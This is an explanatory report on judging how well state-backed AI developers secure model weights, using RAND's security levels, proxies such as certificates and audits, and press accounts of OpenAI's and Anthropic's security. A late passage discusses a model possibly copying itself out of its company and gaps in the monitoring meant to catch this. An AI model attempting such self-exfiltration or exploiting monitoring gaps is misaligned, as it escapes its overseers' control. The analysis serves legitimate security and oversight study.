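# Judging how well state-backed AI developers protect their models from public evidence

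## What is being protected, by whom, and how outsiders judge it

A state-backed AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models and that a government owns, mainly funds or has officially selected. Such developers now work in the Gulf, in Europe and across Asia. Like the leading commercial labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they hold files that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services have reason to copy. Ministries, researchers and other governments want to know how well these developers guard the files, but they cannot test the defences themselves. They use proxies instead, which are public signs such as a security certificate, an audit office's report or a run of job adverts for security engineers. A proxy is less useful the more often badly protected organisations show it too. Its usefulness also depends on what the developer has to protect, which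 for many state-backed developers differs from what a commercial lab must protect.

### Model weights

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over weeks or months until the output is good, and the model's abilities depend on their final values. A.X K2, a large model that the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom built for a government competition, has 688 billion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them), according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*.

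*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit US research organisation RAND, is the most influential account of why these numbers need special protection. Reproducing a leading model from scratch takes computing power, training data and the engineers' methods. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights can skip all of this, but still needs computers to run the model. In 2024, running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the plan of which calculation follows which, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

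The owner cannot enforce its restrictions on a stolen copy. Usage monitoring and account bans run on the owner's servers, and a thief can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. The owner also cannot take the weights back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

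The size of the weights is the defender's main advantage. Compressed to four bits per number, a level at which RAND notes that models still perform decently, 688 billion parameters take up about 344 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive and would cross a one-gigabit office connection in about 46 minutes, but it is far more data than most staff need to move out of a secure system. Size is partly why RAND concentrated on weights, which are too large for an engineer to memorize, unlike a model's architecture.

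### Who counts as state-backed

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own language model, defines "government" broadly. The term covers ministries, state-backed research bodies, and private firms over which the state has enough contractual, regulatory or strategic leverage to put national objectives first. The guide treats control over a model's development as more important than the developer's legal form. For outsiders judging security, however, legal form matters more than the guide suggests, because it determines which public records exist. A national audit office can usually examine a public institute but not a telecoms company, and public bodies in many countries must advertise purchases that a private firm can make without public notice.

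A state-owned institute or group answers to a government as its owner. The standard example is the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which trains the Falcon models. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, combines data centres, model development and applications in one group. The same paper mistakenly credits Falcon to two other Emirati organisations, the company G42 and the university MBZUAI. The mistake is easy to make because the country has several state-linked AI organisations, but it matters here because a certificate held by G42 would not be evidence about TII.

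A public research consortium is a partnership of universities and public computing centres. Switzerland's Apertus models come from one, the Swiss National AI Institute, formed by the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme at the National University of Singapore, is similar to a consortium. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists it among developers of open models.

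SK Telecom is an example of a private company that a government selects or favours. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that in August 2026 South Korea's science ministry narrowed its domestic model project to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and dropped the startup Motif Technologies despite its strong benchmark results. Mistral has a similar but looser tie to government. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to supply AI to public administrations.

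### What stays secret once the weights are public

Many of these developers publish their weights. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) tested models for Dutch government use, including open models such as Apertus that researchers lawfully downloaded from Hugging Face and ran on processors in the City of Amsterdam's cloud account. A thief could run a stolen model the same way. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download one. A developer that publishes every model it trains may therefore have sensible reasons for modest weight security, and a low mark for it would be weak evidence of carelessness.

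Few developers are in that position. Mistral releases some models openly and sells access to others; *From Values to Benchmarks* lists Mistral Small as open and Mistral Medium as commercial. Even an open model's weights are secret until release. Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and some of these predate the safety training. Lu and colleagues describe governments that train existing models further on their own sensitive data inside a secure environment. The resulting weights would be worth protecting even if the original model is freely available.

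Developers also have code, data and know-how to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. These are held in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an outsider can sometimes pick one up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study lists 44 ways to steal them, compared with 38 in RAND's list for weights. It mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. It grades protection in five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, that mirror the levels for weights. So a developer that publishes its weights no longer has to guard the part of its work that is easiest to guard. Lu and colleagues add that a country that also publishes its training data gives up what made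 its model distinctive.

An attacker who altered an open model shortly before its release would reach every organisation that downloads it, including the City of Amsterdam. RAND's levels do not measure protection against this, because the 2024 study covers theft and excludes tampering.

### RAND's five security levels

An organisation's security posture is how well it can prevent, detect and recover from attacks, regardless of what it publishes about itself. RAND's scale grades only how well a system protects model weights, based on the strongest attacker the system would probably stop.

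| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-level attackers in routine operations | Intelligence agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year |
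| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | A handful of operations by the strongest agencies |

For each level, RAND lists the controls it estimates to be the minimum, and each list includes everything in the levels below. At SL2, for example, researchers may keep several copies of the weights on internal servers if every copy is strongly encrypted and none is on a laptop, and the whole development team may have access. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few central places, no more than 20 people can copy them, and other staff work through software that prevents them from extracting them. RAND offers one design in which a server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, extracting a 344-gigabyte file would take about 98 years. RAND advises planning as if a thief needed only a tenth of the file or less, and a tenth would still take almost ten years.

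At SL3, software can enforce the limit on outgoing data, and the limit covers some of the routes to the weights. SL4 requires hardware enforcement, such as low-capacity cables, on every connection out of the protected area, and caps total output at perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can meet this requirement. SL3 also requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. SL4 requires about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience working against, or as, state-level hackers. Headcount is one of the few requirements that outsiders can partly see.

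RAND built the scale from interviews with about 30 experts and presents it as neither a standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The weakest route to the model sets a developer's level, so excellent network defences do not make up for a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. Developers do not announce their level, and even the published estimates for the commercial labs are informal.

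RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and it warns that organisations will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Both points matter particularly for state-backed developers, because a government that owns the developer may simply ask for a copy. Whether that counts as a security failure depends on who is judging, and a foreign partner that shares a model with such a developer may well disagree with the developer's own ministry.

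The scale's levels refer to attackers, and attackers improve, so the controls that RAND matched to each level in 2024 may stop fewer of them now. In May 2025, Thiergart cited someone who had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading labs, published a first draft of what it would take, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no outside connections, containing weight enclaves that are each within a single building and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives.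 The draft also covers research code and the data that goes into and comes out of models, and it addresses sabotage as well as theft. It aims for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, a problem that may be easier for a state-owned institute to solve.

### How a proxy counts as evidence

Outsiders have to rely on public signs to judge how well a developer protects its models, because they cannot check the cables or count the people who can copy the weights. A sign's value as evidence depends on how often well-protected developers show it compared with how often poorly protected ones do. The first frequency divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that a developer is well protected, as estimated before seeing the sign, by this ratio gives the updated odds.

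Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of well-protected developers and 70 percent of poorly protected ones hold a certain certificate, a ratio of about 1.3. Among 100 developers of each kind, 160 hold the certificate, and 90 of those are well protected. Seeing the certificate therefore raises the probability that a developer is well protected from 50 percent to about 56 percent. That is a small gain from a document that may have taken a lot of money and effort to obtain. The effort affects the calculation only to the extent that it keeps poorly protected developers from obtaining the certificate.

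The absence of a sign can be stronger evidence than its presence. In the same invented population, 40 developers lack the certificate and only 10 of those are well protected, so finding no certificate should lower the estimated chance that a developer is well protected from 50 percent to 25. When a sign is rare, its presence is the stronger evidence. If 30 percent of well-protected developers and 5 percent of poorly protected ones publish the results of a serious outside attack test, seeing such results raises a 50 percent estimate to about 86 percent, while their absence lowers it only to about 42.

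The final estimate also depends on the starting point. Someone who thinks only one developer in five is well protected should move from 20 percent to about 24 percent on seeing the 90-to-70 certificate. Weak signs add up slowly, and it would take nine independent ones, each with that same ratio, to raise an even guess above 90 percent. Real signs are seldom independent. The office that obtains a certificate often also writes the published security policy and answers the auditors, so three documents may reflect one competent compliance team. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would overstate the case, at worst by counting one piece of evidence three times.

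Nobody has measured the frequencies, and doing so would require already knowing which developers are well protected. Any ratio for a real proxy is therefore a judgement based on security practice, similar industries or the few cases where a breach showed how well a developer was protected. The ratio also depends on which security levels are being compared. If nearly every organisation at SL2 holds a common certificate that SL1 organisations often lack, the certificate helps to distinguish SL1 from SL2 but not SL3 from SL4.

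## Three views on what public evidence can show

People who judge AI developers from outside disagree about how much public evidence can show. Some think that certificates, published policies and scorecards, read together, allow a useful comparison, and that having to publish pushes developers to improve. Others hold that nobody can compare two developers without access to their internal systems. A third group looks at who backs the developer, because they think government backing itself affects how well a developer is likely to protect its models, though they disagree about whether it helps. Nearly all of these writers have American companies in mind, or public bodies that train no models, so their arguments don't always apply to state-backed developers.

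### The case for disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for requiring developers to disclose their security practices. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for expert advice on governing generative AI in September 2024. The report calls such disclosure "a clear priority", above all about how well developers protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. It notes that RAND's catalogue of weight protections includes controlling access and detecting malicious insiders, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers use these measures.

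They also argue that disclosure changes behaviour. If developers have to publish their safety measures and someone verifies them, a developer that falls short attracts scrutiny and has a reason to catch up. They call this a "race to the top". They usually prefer publication to a confidential report to an agency, because agencies have limited resources and journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. Governments also need the information to check what they are buying.

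One objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. Bommasani and colleagues answer that developers can describe risks in general terms without weakening their defences, and can report specific flaws first to the people able to fix them. They believe the industry could be more open without becoming less secure, because it is far from the best achievable balance between the two. This is harder to accept for the security of model weights than for most subjects. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that RAND's recommended measures include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive. A well-protected developer therefore has a good reason to withhold the details outsiders most want, and outsiders may be unable to tell its silence from a careless developer's.

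Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent checks must accompany disclosure, an approach they call "trust but verify". Their main historical example is the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while its public statements stressed uncertainty. Three people who worked on the report, Rishi Bommasani, A. Feder Cooper and Anka Reuel, also co-wrote the leading proposal for inspection from inside.

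Scorecard makers use companies' disclosures to compare them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies, including the leading commercial labs and Mistral, on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combined public documents with a survey that asked companies about matters they had not published. It also gives each company recommendations that it describes as ways to raise future scores with fairly modest effort.

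*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues more explicitly for the same kind of pressure. The paper, from the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and notes the best provision that any developer had adopted for each. A middling developer could improve a great deal by copying provisions that its competitors already have. This would reduce risk only if better frameworks go with safer practice, an assumption the paper states openly. The paper attributes disagreement between scorecards to differences in what each one measures and does not treat it as a serious problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, who built the scorecard site AI Lab Watch, makes a more modest claim in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He was not happy with his own numbers and saw the site mainly as a collection of information, but he thought the numbers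 "much better than nothing".

Buyers have a practical reason to rely on public signs, because they have to approve or reject suppliers whether or not the evidence is good. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, describes security chiefs facing approval bottlenecks, engineers kept waiting and risk decisions turning into guesswork. Its answer was RiskRubric.ai, which grades more than 40 models from A to F. The grades cover how models behave and what their developers publish about them, not how the developers store the weights. But the same reasoning supports relying on security certificates. A bank with hundreds of suppliers cannot inspect them all, and one auditor's certificate can serve every customer. The bank also needs less from a certificate than a foreign ministry would, because it only has to decide whether a supplier is acceptable, not which of two developers would resist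 an intelligence agency for longer.

### The case for inspection from inside

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that no amount of public information can support well-founded trust in the most advanced developers. Many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Developers that allow outside assessments can largely control their timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful, since companies may keep their strongest models for internal use and withhold details that would help attackers.

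Their argument most relevant to weights concerns what they call a boundary mismatch. A company may defend its public service well, with strong logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, while leaving its training systems, weight storage and code repositories more exposed. An outsider can test the public service, but a thief who wants the weights will go for the storage. Similarly, an auditor could be right about a developer's best-known model and still give a misleading picture of the company, because developers keep many others, including checkpoints, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and sometimes copies of the weights in a customer's own data centre.

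They therefore want auditors to have access to staff, model internals, training records, incident reports, records of decisions and accounts of how the company uses its computing power. To protect the company's secrets, auditors could work on its premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

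Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). These measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, whereas RAND's security levels measure how strong the protection is. An audit could therefore establish with high assurance that a developer's security is very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
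| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an interface, written company statements, a few internal documents and interviews | Glaring gaps between stated policies and internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, past incidents, decision records, interviews across departments | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
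| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and relevant staff, authority to examine any system | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

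The AAL-1 row is the strongest argument against relying on public documents. At that level, even auditors who have seen internal papers and interviewed key staff cannot tell whether the company does what its papers describe. Someone who has read only a certificate and a published policy knows less than those auditors. If Brundage and colleagues are right, a fair comparison of two developers' security would require auditing both at AAL-2 or above.

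Few developers have had an audit like that. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. They think a company's security changes slowly enough for a deep review once or twice a year, but findings about a model's behaviour can go out of date within days.

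The scheme fits many state-backed developers poorly. It covers models with secret weights and performance within about a year of the best. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors who are free of political influence, with governments accrediting and supervising them. That separation works less well for a state-owned institute, because the government that accredits the auditor may also own the developer.

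Inspection could also produce better public evidence. In *After Mythos*, a memo on American policy, Rosen and Covino propose that the federal government accredit independent verifiers, and suggest that accreditation could become a condition for government contracts or serve as a signal of quality. Outsiders would still be reading a document, but they would know how much access the verifiers had. Mitch and colleagues think the value of such a document depends on who sets the requirements. They expect a voluntary, industry-run scheme to adopt weaker standards so that developers will join, and a mandatory scheme with government inspections and attack tests to set the highest standards.

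### Government backing as evidence

Some people expect government backing to help because governments have capabilities and resources that private companies do not. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), government cybersecurity agencies have offensive capabilities and threat intelligence that private security teams cannot get, and could use them to test AI labs' defences. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources" against state attackers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers the extreme case of a single project under direct American government control, starts from the possibility that the private sector cannot secure very powerful AI.

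Mitch and colleagues describe the help that agencies could give. Intelligence that a foreign state is targeting AI developers would help a lab decide how much to spend on security, and details of the attackers' current methods would help it choose defences. Agencies could also test a lab's systems by attacking them and help vet its staff, as the government already does for transport workers. But the researchers' interviewees complained that official information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there are too many agencies to deal with. One industry expert said that agencies share too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too little analysis that would help executives make decisions.

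A state-owned developer may be well placed to receive this help, but the argument has two weak points. First, these authors want the American government to help private companies, and if it does, state-backed developers will not be the only ones with such help. Second, few governments have agencies as capable as America's, so one state's backing may be worth much less than another's.

The sceptics draw on the record of public bodies. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or temporarily filled in 2023–24. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee called the government "unwilling to pay" the salaries needed for good security staff. The government estimates that outdated systems make up 28 percent of public sector IT, according to Think Digital Partners'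 *Government defences outpaced by hostile states and criminals* (2025). Its deputy chief information security officer told a parliamentary committee that departments had "extremely low levels of resilience". The sceptics expect a developer that hires on public pay scales and uses public systems to have the same problems.

Shared facilities are a further worry, because an attacker can target whichever member of a public consortium is easiest to break into. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described how China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly by going after the less secure of the many companies working on it. This happened even though the project had strong government backing and more than $50 billion of intellectual property to protect.

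Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one centralised American project with several separate ones. The research group expects a single project to have more money and access to the government's best security, but also to attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier, and to have more people and buildings to protect if it grew large enough. Some of these effects could cancel out, and Forethought cannot tell whether theft would become more or less likely. It adds that a government could provide or require strong security at private companies without merging them, so protection may depend more on government action than on state ownership.

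### Where the views part

How much a certificate shows about the protection of model weights depends on its scope and on the controls the auditor checks. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of controls and guidance, including ISO 27002, the catalogue of controls that accompanies ISO 27001. They found no detailed standard for several of the measures, such as limits on output rates and monitoring of how staff and software interact with the weights. A developer could therefore pass a conventional audit without the auditor checking those measures.

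National audit offices come closest to letting outsiders see inside an organisation, since they examine internal systems and publish their findings. The sceptics' argument assumes that findings about ministries also apply to AI institutes, although an institute may pay more and run newer machines. If they do not apply, the British evidence is of little use for judging a state-owned developer.

Breach disclosures are useful for comparing developers only if they rise and fall with actual breaches. Brundage and colleagues cite two frontier companies that had research secrets stolen and think there are probably many similar cases that are not public. A developer that detects intrusions well may disclose more of them than one that never notices them.

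Job adverts could show whether a developer is building the security team that RAND's higher levels require. They could equally come from an employer that cannot keep its staff, and the British vacancies suggest that the number of posts advertised can be very different from the number of people at work. Optimists about government backing also have to account for help that never appears in adverts, such as specialists on loan from an intelligence agency.

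The Future of Life Institute, whose index relies partly on published commitments, concedes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI these are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Brundage and colleagues would take that as a reason to bring in auditors. Bommasani and colleagues would still find the commitments useful. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. Such reports are easier to check when the policy is public.

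## What is known about the leading commercial labs

The most specific public rating of the leading commercial labs' security comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. At that level, RAND expects a developer to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders but not intelligence agencies. The rating is rough, but it fits what Anthropic published in August about its own weaknesses.

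### The December 2026 ratings

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, whom the Financial Times did not name. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security, and thought the government should require more of them.

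Nobody has published the reviews, and accounts differ on how the reviewers worked. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), describes new assessments carried out at the two companies, which could suggest that the reviewers had inside access. Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the assessments and, according to Faisal, said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Anthropic should know whether RAND's staff saw those systems, but it also has an interest in discounting a poor result. Faisal reports no reply from OpenAI. Reuters could not verify the story and got no immediate response from either company.

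"Just below SL3" is an informal phrase, because RAND's scale has no half-levels, and a developer that meets nearly all of the SL3 list is strictly at SL2. The phrase probably means that a company has most of the SL3 controls but lacks a few. The risk depends heavily on which ones are missing. Without a limit on outgoing data, a criminal group that got in might copy the weights within hours, whereas being a few people short of RAND's minimum for the security team might make little difference.

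The level is also more informative than the headlines. The title of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) would be true of any developer below SL4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) is more useful because it notes that the rating applies to the labs and not to particular models. A lab may guard its newest model more closely than an older one, or one data centre better than another, and a single level does not show these differences.

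To improve, according to Rosen, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. On her account, the labs are at this level partly because all of this would slow down their research, and money alone would not fix the problem. She wanted the American government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

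The ratings appeared the same week the NSA warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries threatening current encryption, although American officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. RAND's scale does not cover such discoveries. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model for decades would not delay the theft of a short document. At a lab that meets SL3 for weights, research could therefore be much easier to steal than the weights.

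### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, includes an appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of it, summarises which attackers the company claims to stop and which it does not. The company's protections follow its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to a different scale from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. The table compares Anthropic's statement with RAND's levels, but the match is approximate because the two use different categories.

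| Attacker | RAND level that should stop it | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) | About SL2 | In scope |
| Cybercriminal groups | SL3 | In scope |
| Corporate spies | SL3 | In scope |
| Sophisticated insiders | SL3 or higher | Out of scope |
| State agencies using known flaws and stolen passwords | SL4 | On neither list |
| State agencies using chains of new flaws | SL4 or SL5 | Out of scope |

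Anthropic's exclusion of state attackers specifically mentions attacks that chain several zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) to get through successive defences. This leaves it unclear how the company would fare against an intelligence agency that used cheaper methods. The exclusion also covers more attacks as zero-days become easier to find. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability and delayed its general release until the company had stronger safeguards.

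The insider row fits the December rating well. A company that can stop criminals and industrial spies, but doesn't claim to stop its most capable insiders, is plausibly at or just below SL3. Faisal adds that Anthropic considers its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, so the shortfall affects more than a year of its models.

Anthropic also says that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. This claim deserves less weight than its statements about its own security, because Anthropic is an outsider to its competitors' systems and its own shortfall is less embarrassing if the whole industry shares it. The claim is at least consistent with RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5.

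The appendix lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to weights, staff log in with physical security keys from authorised devices, and privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour. Only approved programs can run, and the company divides its network into separate parts. It limits how fast data can leave and where cloud storage can be located, rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations, and monitors centrally for unusual activity.

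Anthropic's ten controls look like a list from RAND's SL3, but their names alone don't show which security level they meet. For example, a limit on outgoing data could be a thousand times looser than RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, someone could copy out a 344-gigabyte model in about 36 days, and a tenth of it in under four. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. The redactions follow RAND's advice, but they remove information an outsider would need to determine the level.

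The mentions of cloud storage and cloud accounts suggest that Anthropic keeps at least some weights with cloud providers, and RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can meet SL4's limit on output. If both are true, adding software controls would not be enough to reach SL4, and Anthropic would need different infrastructure or special arrangements with its providers.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences. And the company keeps closing legitimate ways to access a model's abilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

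Among other threats, Anthropic is trying to prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Its main defences replace the model's visible reasoning with shorter paraphrases. To test them, the company trained base models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In July 2026 they applied only to one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. A state that cannot steal the weights may therefore still gain some of a model's capabilities through the public service, and weight-security levels do not measure that risk.

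Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fable's additional restrictions come from separate software that blocks dangerous requests, so someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos 5.

RAND's scale grades protection against human attackers, but Anthropic also considers whether one of its own models might copy itself out of the company. It argues that its controls would probably catch such an attempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from doing this. Part of the disagreement is about monitoring. Anthropic checks every completion (a piece of model output) from common agent software when the model reasons at length, but only 0.2 percent of some other traffic in which models use tools. It says the monitoring does not cover all internal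 use by AI agents and can be disabled in simple ways. An employee at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

That test is closer to an inspection from inside than anything known about the December reviews, but it covered monitoring, not weight storage. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the whole risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, and it puts security first among the areas to improve.

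### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Much less is known about the other two labs. The estimate of OpenAI's security level is based on Rosen and on unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The press accounts include no admission by OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's. Anthropic's remark about frontier developers in general implicitly covers OpenAI, but it doesn't specify which attackers OpenAI could stop.

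The December ratings do not include Google DeepMind. Its security level may differ from that of the other two companies, since Google has run its own data centres and a large security organisation for many years. That experience does not establish that it meets SL4, which demands physical limits that ordinary corporate security does not include. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make promises about weight security in their safety frameworks, but those promises do not establish that either company has reached the level it promised.

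Recent break-ins reveal little about how well the leading labs protect their weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) recounts how a small Indian security firm got into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. The following month, another group of friendly hackers reached Anthropic's internal messages. Getting into OpenAI does not show that the company is below SL3, because SL3 puts the weights behind additional barriers that should hold even after an attacker has entered the ordinary office systems.

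### Where the knowledge comes from

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who have studied the companies closely and from a company's admissions against its own interest. At least in the published accounts, Rosen and the paper's other sources did not cite the proxies that outsiders usually rely on, such as the companies' certificates, job adverts and safety index scores.

An admission of that kind is strong evidence that a developer is below SL4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of developers at SL4 or above would publish a statement that sophisticated state attackers are out of scope, against 40 percent of developers below SL4. Someone who thought a developer was equally likely to be in either group should be about 95 percent confident that it is below SL4 after seeing the statement. Silence is much weaker evidence, since someone who gave a developer a 5 percent chance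 of being at SL4 or above should move only to about 8 percent if it had admitted nothing. A state-backed developer that publishes no account of its weaknesses should therefore get almost no credit for the lack of admissions.

The December ratings and the August admission may not be independent. If Anthropic is right that RAND had no inside access, the reviewers must have relied on outside evidence, and the company's own risk report would have been an obvious source. The dates of the reviews are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether RAND had seen the report. If it had, the ratings would be partly based on the admission, at least for Anthropic.

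If Anthropic's objection is accurate, RAND's staff placed two companies on a five-level scale from outside, and for one of them their result was close to the company's own account. That would be modest evidence that experts can estimate a level without access, contrary to the view that only inspection from inside can support a comparison. But these two companies publish far more about their security than most developers, and they have many former employees and advisers who can talk to researchers. The method might work badly on a developer that publishes less or has fewer such contacts.

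Securities filings are a newer source of information. Anthropic filed for its initial public offering in late October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192*, where he also took an interest in how the company's message to investors differed from its other statements. American law makes a company liable if such a filing misstates or omits something that matters to investors, which discourages overstating how safe the company is. But it doesn't produce precise admissions. Almost every technology company warns investors that hackers might steal its secrets, so the warning alone barely distinguishes a well-protected company from a badly protected one.

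Companies listed on American exchanges must describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, and American companies must generally also report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These rules cover few state-backed developers, since government institutes and university consortia have no shareholders to inform. SK Telecom is an exception because its shares also trade in New York, so it files annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

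### How earlier estimates held up

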